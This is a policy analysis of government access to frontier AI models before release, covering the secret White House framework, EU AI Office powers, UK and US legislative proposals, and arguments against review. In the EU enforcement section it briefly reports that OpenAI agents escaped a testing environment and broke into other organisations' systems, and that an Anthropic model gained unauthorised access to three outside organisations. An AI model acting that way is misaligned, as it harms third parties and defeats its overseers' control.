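On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by the deadline but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies, and it emerged that the White House did not plan to publish it.

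The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read the framework. But the order does not require its publication. The official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

People with very different views of AI regulation objected. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Cato Institute (2026) argued that a hidden testing regime is contrary to the rule of law.

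In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Its 28 signatories, with Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology listed first, range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accept that the government may need to withhold some portions. But they want to see the standards, the requirements and how the process operates, because the framework gives the government first access to very powerful technology and, in their view, power to restrict the public's access.

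The groups also point out that Congress is considering its own AI rules and needs to know what the administration is doing. A pending bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). It is hard to judge whether that would be an improvement without knowing how the voluntary version works. In the related *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked for the standards behind any restriction on a frontier model. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

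The administration's replies are fairly weak. Agencies often publish documents they expect to revise, so the framework could be published while it is still evolving. A better defence would be that a voluntary arrangement between officials and a few companies resembles a contract, and the parties to a contract don't owe everyone a copy. But this arrangement also affects outsiders, such as a hospital that hopes to become a trusted partner or a developer that wasn't at the meeting.

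Administration officials told CAISI, the civilian tester, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If outsiders can see neither the NSA's tests nor CAISI's, they have to rely on developers and foreign institutes such as AISI for information about American models.

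### Smaller and open-source developers

The companies that have read the framework know what to prepare and when to approach the government. A start-up that hasn't read it may learn this late, perhaps when a customer asks whether its model has been through the review. The coalition warns in its letter that this could entrench the largest labs. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

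The exclusion was only partial. Forlini's sources said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the 4 August meeting, alongside Meta and Nvidia, which both support open-weight models. Officials also told attendees that the review would not cover open-weight models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So most of the developers left out have no immediate duties under the framework, and few small companies can build a model that hacks as well as the leading ones.

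That could change quickly. The Daily Signal reported the day after the meeting that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. The security case for doing so is good, because a developer can't recall an open-weight model after release, so only the first look could prevent harm. But the developers with the most to lose from a badly designed process would then have had no chance to comment on it. Publishing the procedure without the test tasks would remove most of this disadvantage at little risk.

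### The fight over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group accuses the executive branch of "deciding which models may be released, when, and to whom", almost entirely in secret. The text of the order gives officials no such power, but the group says the practice differs from the text, which is difficult to confirm or refute without the framework. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wants rigorous tests of frontier models but does not trust this administration to run them unobserved.

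The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages that revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In a court filing on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework, the terms for joining the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, the documents naming the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

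On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. The office did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the list, which covers 60 pages:

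- The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government offered no other record on that subject.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model".

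The messages show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists. This suggests that a developer submits a list of customers and officials approve names from it, which would give the government more control than the order's word "collaborate" implies.

The government relies partly on the national security exemption to withhold the framework. That exemption protects only properly classified information, and the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the final text may include secret details such as the threshold. The government also claims the privilege for internal deliberations, which normally covers drafts and advice; its use for a finished policy is more doubtful. Sam Hammond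 of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, argued in August that the agencies involved could not claim executive privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

No published version of the framework was known in early December 2026. The September accord that Duball described is public, but it is a separate document. Several basic facts about the NSA's review therefore remain unknown:

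- where the threshold lies, and which models the NSA has designated;
- which developers take part, and whether any has refused;
- who the trusted partners are, and who prevails if a developer and the government disagree about one;
- whether allied governments can be partners, which Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish, or whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with them, a question raised by Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*;
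- what agencies may do with a model during the 30 days, and whether they must give it up afterwards;
- what happens if officials find a serious danger and the developer still wants to launch. The Brennan Center asked in June who would have the final say in such a case, and the government has not given a public answer.

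## The case for a regulator with legal power to demand access

The White House won't publish the framework that sets out what the US government may do with a developer's unreleased model. In the European Union, a developer can find most of this information in the Official Journal. Supporters of legal access want every country to follow the EU's approach. A published law would specify what a regulator can demand and the penalty for refusing, and a company could appeal if it thought the regulator was wrong.

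British MPs made this case in November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They praised AISI and the voluntary cooperation behind its work, but argued that cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act when official testers and the company disagree about the model's safety. They also think that a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks the public has to accept.

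A legal power to demand access would matter if a company stopped sharing its models or a new one never started, so the case for it does not assume that today's developers are hiding things. Companies that already share their models would lose little if a law required it. A parliament that waited until a company withheld a model would still be drafting its bill when that model was already in use.

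### What the AI Office can ask for

The EU AI Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and more on providers of models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the AI Office can request the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach first.

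The office needs one of two grounds to demand access to the model itself under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's official text. Either the information obtained under Article 91 was not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or the office wants to investigate systemic risks. A typical reason for such an investigation would be an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. The office must also consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The request for access must state the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

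The European Commission set out the details in July. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to ask for the source code, the model's parameters, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider may not impose technical limits that obstruct a proper evaluation. These limits presumably include safeguards that make a model refuse the testers' questions.

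The Commission can also make the provider switch off the logs that would record what the testers do. Otherwise, the company could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well. Voluntary testers who work through a developer's interface have to trust the developer not to read their questions.

Neither article mentions a right to interview the company's engineers. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, but that is more useful to someone reporting misconduct than to a tester with an ordinary technical question.

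If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can use Article 93 to require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. According to Lawfare, the provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make those binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The July regulation lets it keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and there appears, at first sight, to be an infringement.

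Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Lawfare puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. Under Article 101, the same limits apply to a company that refuses access to a model or gives the office misleading information.

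A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to submit a reply of up to 50 pages to the preliminary findings. It can see the documents the Commission relies on, with other firms' secrets blacked out, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Executive Order 14409 offers developers nothing similar, since it expressly creates no enforceable rights.

### Whether the powers reach an unreleased model

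The Act's definitions suggest that these powers often don't apply before a model is launched. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024) includes the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. Read strictly, Article 92 does not cover a model that only the developer's own staff have used, however dangerous it is.

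There are decent arguments, however, that the Act applies before a model is released. Article 55 makes providers assess the systemic risks of developing a model as well as those of selling it, and it would be odd for a duty about development to start only at launch. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen long before release. The emergency power to keep a model off the market would be most useful before release, although the Commission could also use it to halt further sales.

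A model may also reach the market earlier than its developer thinks. Under the Act, supplying a model in the course of business counts as making it available on the market, even if it is free. A developer that gives a model to trusted partners in Europe may therefore have placed it on the EU market weeks before general release. It could avoid this by choosing only partners outside Europe, but that would leave European defenders worse off.

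In May, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview from EU bodies, a Commission spokesperson said that the August powers would secure access "if needed", as LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The EU's courts have not yet settled whether those powers cover models that are not on the EU market. Until they do, the safest reading is that the AI Office has a clear right to examine models on the EU market and an arguable right to examine others. It can still learn something about unreleased models by asking a company with older models on sale how it tests new ones.

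### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives companies a ready way to show that they comply with the Act. According to Lawfare, the Commission has also promised to trust signatories more and told other companies to expect more requests, and more detailed ones.

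Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a Model Report before it places a systemic-risk model on the market. The report covers the risks the signatory looked for, its test results and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions.

The company must hand over the report by launch. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 working days later, with a shorter interim version in the meantime. Officials could therefore start reading on the day the public gets the model.

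The Code's rule on external evaluators takes effect earlier. As part of its risk assessment, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its internal tests. The company can skip this if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often because there are so few evaluators. The company also chooses the evaluators, so the AI Office reads the results of tests it did not design.

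Neither the Act nor the Code obliges a developer to give officials a new model for a fixed period before launch. So on paper, the voluntary American review gives officials earlier access than EU law does when a developer takes part, although the European right to access is stronger.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office started using its powers on 24 August, three weeks after it got them. It sent model providers a letter titled "Simple request for information", with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques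 de sécurité*). Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests, but dated the letters to 1 September.

The Commission's language soon sharpened. When a journalist asked on 11 September about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

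In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient.

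*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a testing environment, and the Act's definitions are least clear about such environments. If the office persists, the case could clarify how far its powers extend before release. By early December, no fine or compulsory evaluation under Article 92 had become public, so the office had used only the mildest of its tools.

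The October requests are relevant to the objection that companies will be wary of a body that can fine them, because the companies' voluntary disclosures had left out things that officials wanted to know. This weakens the claim that regulators can get everything they need through goodwill, but it doesn't prove that they will get more through compulsion, since nobody outside the office knows how the companies answered.

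Companies' wariness is rational, although the Act gives them some reason to be open. Misleading the office is itself punishable, and a company that admits a weakness can offer a fix and may avoid a finding against it. But a developer that discovers a flaw a week before launch, and isn't sure the law requires it to report the flaw, would probably still rather tell a technical institute than the office.

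### Staff, experts and secure computers

A more practical criticism of the EU's approach is that the AI Office can't make full use of its powers. Some of its officials told Politico in the spring that it was understaffed and lacked the authority to respond to a major crisis, LaCasse reported. Lawfare describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

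Independent experts could do some of the work, but the July regulation makes them hard to find. In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The organisations that know most about testing frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, gained much of that knowledge by working with developers. There is good reason for the rule, and it doesn't automatically exclude them, but if applied strictly it would rule out any tester who had contracted with a provider within the past year.

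The right to demand a model's parameters is of little use to a regulator without secure computers to keep them on. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends shared secure infrastructure for outside testing, along with common terms for the depth of access. Without such infrastructure, the regulator would have to run the tests that need the deepest access on the developer's own machines.

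A law that looks strict can also fail because the regulator has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed an American proposal to require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could launch anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to enforce it. But without a deadline, a slow agency could delay a safe model indefinitely.

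This objection applies just as much to voluntary testing, as CAISI's budget shows. It also affects some legal powers more than others. A request for documents takes the regulator a few days to draft and leaves most of the work to the company, whereas an evaluation needs specialists, computing power and time. A poorly funded regulator can still collect useful records, and it would be sensible to start there, as the AI Office has done.

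### Laws in California, Congress and China

California relies on disclosure. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers.

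The law does not entitle any official to use a model, but it does require large developers to send the emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials may therefore read about the dangers of a model that nobody outside the company has tried, although only as the company describes them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and enables government bodies to check it. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Writing rules too early may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. Government checking is the weaker part of the approach so far, and the report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

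Two bipartisan bills in the US Congress go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would make frontier developers register, publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo a yearly audit by an outside auditor licensed by the government. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

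The audits are the part of the bill most relevant to early access. Private firms with a public licence would carry them out, which would spare the government from hiring hundreds of specialists. But the audits would be a year apart, and a developer can release several frontier models in that time. One of the bill's supporters, Representative Scott Peters, wants national standards to replace a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte), so the bill could also displace state laws such as California's.

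The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, deals with a later stage. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Tom's Hardware, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*), so it might not cover a new developer with a dangerous model and few customers.

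The sponsors of this bill describe it as a way to stop a model that is already in use. A secretary who could shut down a model but had no testers would have to learn about the danger from the developer or from the harm the model had caused. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act still in committee. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill in September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

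China has had compulsory checks for longer than any of these places. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice the filing works much like an approval, because regulators test the model themselves and companies wait for the result before they launch. Officials can also demand information about the training data and the algorithm.

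The Chinese tests mostly cover different dangers, though. A technical standard from 2024 has companies test their models with at least 2,000 questions about 31 kinds of risk, and the first group on its list is content that violates "core socialist values". A model that is excellent at hacking could still pass. The measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. China comes closest to licensing, but its system covers a chatbot's public answers more than the abilities that worry security agencies.

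### Whether Britain should act alone

In early 2024, before Britain's Labour Party came to power, its technology spokesman Peter Kyle said the party would make it "statutory" for companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government (Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*). Labour moved more slowly in government. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually play a part, but that AISI was already receiving recent frontier models before release (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). In August he told Reuters that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, as Sandle reported.

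In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report's examples include profiling prisoners and face recognition in public places, so it supports having an AI regulator more than it supports giving that regulator early access to frontier models. The government let the deadline for a response pass without making any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The business committee's report in November is more relevant because its list of ten gaps in British law includes the lack of any power to obtain a model, verify a developer's safety claims or halt a release.

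Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said in a speech in Doha on 5 December that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight models, before commercial release. She said this should become as normal as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a British testing law the next day. He argued on the BBC that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so British legislation could do little to restrain it and might leave the country without the models it needs to protect itself (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). He also said that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026)).

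Reynolds has a point about dependence. The business committee itself accepts that most of the companies that build the leading models are headquartered outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer might well postpone a British launch even if it would never skip a European one.

But he was arguing partly against laws that would slow AI development, and a duty to let AISI test a model for a few weeks is a much smaller demand. Companies that already give AISI their models are unlikely to leave the country because a law requires them to continue. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, writes that "we have stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models". He adds that most frontier developers agreed to voluntary safety principles at a summit in Seoul, and that these could form much of a law.

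If a company refuses access, a regulator's last resort is to keep the model out of the country, which is the outcome Reynolds wants to avoid. Developers know that British banks and ministries want the best models, so they may doubt that a British regulator would carry out the threat. Fines would be more credible, at least against companies with staff and revenue in Britain. Copying the EU's requirements would also help, because developers have to meet those anyway.

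A British law would also have to settle who does the testing. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, supports a narrow bill on frontier AI but wants AISI to stay out of regulation, arguing that fining companies would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Another body would then have to enforce the law. Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the ICO, have no power to approve or refuse an AI product in advance, and that regulators told a parliamentary committee their powers cover only how organisations deploy and use AI. Splitting the roles would protect engineers' frank conversations with AISI only if the law also limited what AISI may pass on to the regulator.

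For now the government is focusing on an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which it hopes to negotiate during its 2027 G20 presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing British protections before the talks finish. If Britain waits for other countries, AISI's access will depend on developers' consent for at least another year.

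## The case against government review before release

Most opponents of government review object to officials deciding whether a model can be released, not to officials seeing it. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) rejects any rule requiring developers to get permission, but wants Congress to give CAISI more money for testing. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) also backs CAISI's voluntary tests. For these tests, Ball and Frazier (2026) propose in *Kicking the Tires* that developers give CAISI any model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before general release.

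Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes a similar position in an article that the advocacy group Encode reprinted. She thinks CISA should have had early access to Mythos Preview, but she would prefer that officials advise rather than hold a veto. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) comes closer to doing without officials, relying instead on developers' own caution and on lawsuits after harm occurs.

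Opponents of review make five main arguments. Four of them (about leverage, delay, competition at home and competition from abroad) are mainly arguments against letting the government block a release. The fifth, about theft, applies just as much to giving the government access to a model before release.

### Leverage over developers

Castro and Loesel both argue that a power to approve models would become a power over the companies that make them. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

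1. A developer earns nothing from a new model until it releases it, and rivals catch up within months.
2. An official who can withhold approval can therefore cost the company more than it would lose by giving in to most demands.
3. Officials often want things from AI companies that have nothing to do with a new model's safety.
4. So some official will eventually trade approval for one of those things.

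Loesel expects the demands to spread to the content of a model's answers. One administration might ask whether a model refuses to help build cyber weapons, and a later one might ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Developers may also restrict answers without being asked. The Cato Institute, writing about a bill that combines voluntary standards with outside audits, worries that developers would narrow the range of lawful content their models produce out of caution.

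Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence that officials make unrelated demands and punish refusals. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI use (Fortune, 2026). Castro points out that the dispute would have been very different if the government could also have held up every model Anthropic wanted to sell.

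Courts give developers some protection, but not consistently. Lin had already ruled provisionally for Anthropic in March, about a month after the dispute began. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The Washington case concerns a different rule and was still pending in late August (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)).

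The best reply is that the Pentagon did all this without any authority over releases. An administration that wants to punish a developer can already use procurement rules or export controls, so denying it a licensing power would leave much of its leverage in place. Londoño (2026), a firm opponent of licensing, accepts part of this. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, he argues that the present informal review may be worse than an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, because a formal regulator would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to write a narrow statute.

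A statute would reduce the danger of officials using a veto as leverage, but not remove it. If an official holds up a model for three more weeks and cites an odd test result, a judge will struggle to tell whether the motive was spite or caution, and the model may be out of date before the case is over. A veto would also give the government more power over developers than it already has, because it can keep a new model from every customer, not just the federal ones. The leverage argument is therefore very strong against an open-ended veto, but weaker against one that expires on a fixed date unless a court extends it.

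### What a review would cost in time

Castro argues that compulsory review would hold back useful products and discourage experiments. Developers release new models months apart, but government reviews tend to be slow, and users lose out every week they wait. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft.

The first version of Executive Order 14409 allowed up to 90 days to review an AI model, and the second allowed up to 30. Nobody in Washington has proposed a review that lasts for years. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. A 30-day review would take up about 20 percent of that interval, and a 90-day review about 59 percent.

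A review takes up a larger share of the time between releases when models come out closer together. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* dates Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to November 2025 and Opus 4.6 to February 2026. They were less than three months apart, so a 30-day review would have taken up more than a third of that time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April and GPT-5.6 on 26 June. A 90-day review of GPT-5.6 would have had to start in March, before GPT-5.5 was out.

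But a review delays a launch by less than its full length if officials test the model while the developer is still testing it. If Anthropic needs three weeks for its own final tests and officials start on the same day, a 30-day review adds only nine days, or 6 percent of the 153-day interval. A 90-day review still adds 69 days, or 45 percent.

A review that took up a fifth of the interval between models would delay each model by up to a month, but it would not slow progress by a fifth. Anthropic's researchers can work on the next model while officials test the current one, so the interval would stay about the same unless the company needed customers' experience with one model to build the next.

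These estimates can be compared with one actual delay, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the planned date, according to reporting that the Center for American Progress cites. OpenAI accepted the delay but said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", as the risk consultancy RANE reported.

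Twelve days without access to a model matter more to people who defend computer systems than to most other customers. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) cites security experts who warned that restrictions on Anthropic's models kept defenders from finding flaws before attackers did. Attackers, meanwhile, can use any model that is already public. In October, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

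Toner adds an objection that is more about safety than business. Many of the worst risks come from how developers use their models internally, and a barrier to release doesn't address those risks. It also lengthens the period when a company has a powerful model that independent experts can't examine.

Supporters of review can answer that an early release also helps attackers. That is a good answer if defenders have the model before release, as OpenAI's partners did, but not if they also have to wait, as they do under Executive Order 14409. Officials could avoid most of the harm from this delay by giving security teams access on the same day as the government.

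### Large firms and small ones

Lyons argues that the costs of a licence are largely the same for every applicant, so a company like OpenAI can absorb them much more easily than a start-up can. Some start-ups will therefore never apply, and established firms will face less competition. He notes that few economists were surprised when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023.

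Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* reaches a similar conclusion without sharing Lyons's faith in free markets. It argues that the leading developers benefit from choosing the trusted partners jointly with the White House. The order sets no criteria for choosing the partners, and one law firm has already advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively".

Lyons's version is weakest on the size of the cost. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a few weeks of paperwork would make little difference to who can afford to build one, and CAISI's tests are a government service. Supporters of compulsory review also aim it at large developers. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, for example, proposes that officials check frontier models for their potential to cause catastrophic harm.

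Officials would have to raise the threshold every few months, though, or a rule written for the largest developers would start to apply to small ones whose models are no longer unusual. A political system that is slow to pass laws will probably also be slow to make these updates.

Small customers may suffer sooner than small developers. Legion, a start-up that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government when the export order cut off its access. It told the court that every day without the model sidelined its engineers and threatened its survival (Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*). A large bank in the same position might get onto a list of trusted partners.

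### Foreign and open-weight models

American law mainly binds American companies. If foreign developers release comparable models soon after American ones, anyone who wants to do harm can use those instead. Castro concludes that compulsory review would weaken American developers without preventing access to dangerous abilities. He compares it to restricting encryption in mainstream American products while criminals get it elsewhere.

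The strength of this argument depends on how soon "soon afterwards" is. Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models, most of which are now Chinese, trail the best closed ones. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also tested them on simulated networks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index that combines many tests of general ability.

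| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability overall | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

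It isn't clear whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. By AISI's tests, they have gained ground in hacking, where they lagged by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model for hacking at its release, was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

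Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so there is fairly little point in withholding a closed model for years. Attackers would get similar abilities for less money from an open-weight model, whose safeguards they can remove. AISI spent about $85 on a long simulated attack with Opus 4.6 and estimated $46 for the same run with GLM-5.2. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that companies that serve models from their own computers are often best placed to spot and stop abuse. A rule that drives users to downloaded models gives up that protection.

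The same lag is a good reason to give officials early access. If a dangerous ability will be freely available in about half a year, defenders have only that long to prepare, and they can learn what to prepare for from a month of advance testing. AISI draws this conclusion from its own figures.

If a review held up American releases by a full 30 days and Chinese developers lost no time, it would use up about a quarter of a four-month American lead, or a seventh of a seven-month one. A 90-day delay would use up about three-quarters or two-fifths. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a delay would also hold up distillation, the practice of copying a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories do this to its models, and they can't do it to a model that hasn't been released.

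### Theft and misuse by agencies

Government review could also make a model easier to steal, though critics mention this danger less often than others and few develop the argument. Testers often get a version with reduced safeguards, and every agency that can use it adds staff, accounts and computers that a spy could compromise. A theft could spread the abilities that officials hope to contain.

Ball and Frazier say in their one sentence on the matter that CISA must handle what it receives carefully, or developers may conclude that "cooperation invites leakage". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) raises the question of what legal protection shared material would have. That protection may depend on a cybersecurity law that, as of June, Congress had extended only to 30 September.

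No agency is publicly known to have lost an unreleased AI model, but security agencies have lost dangerous software. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, and within weeks other hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

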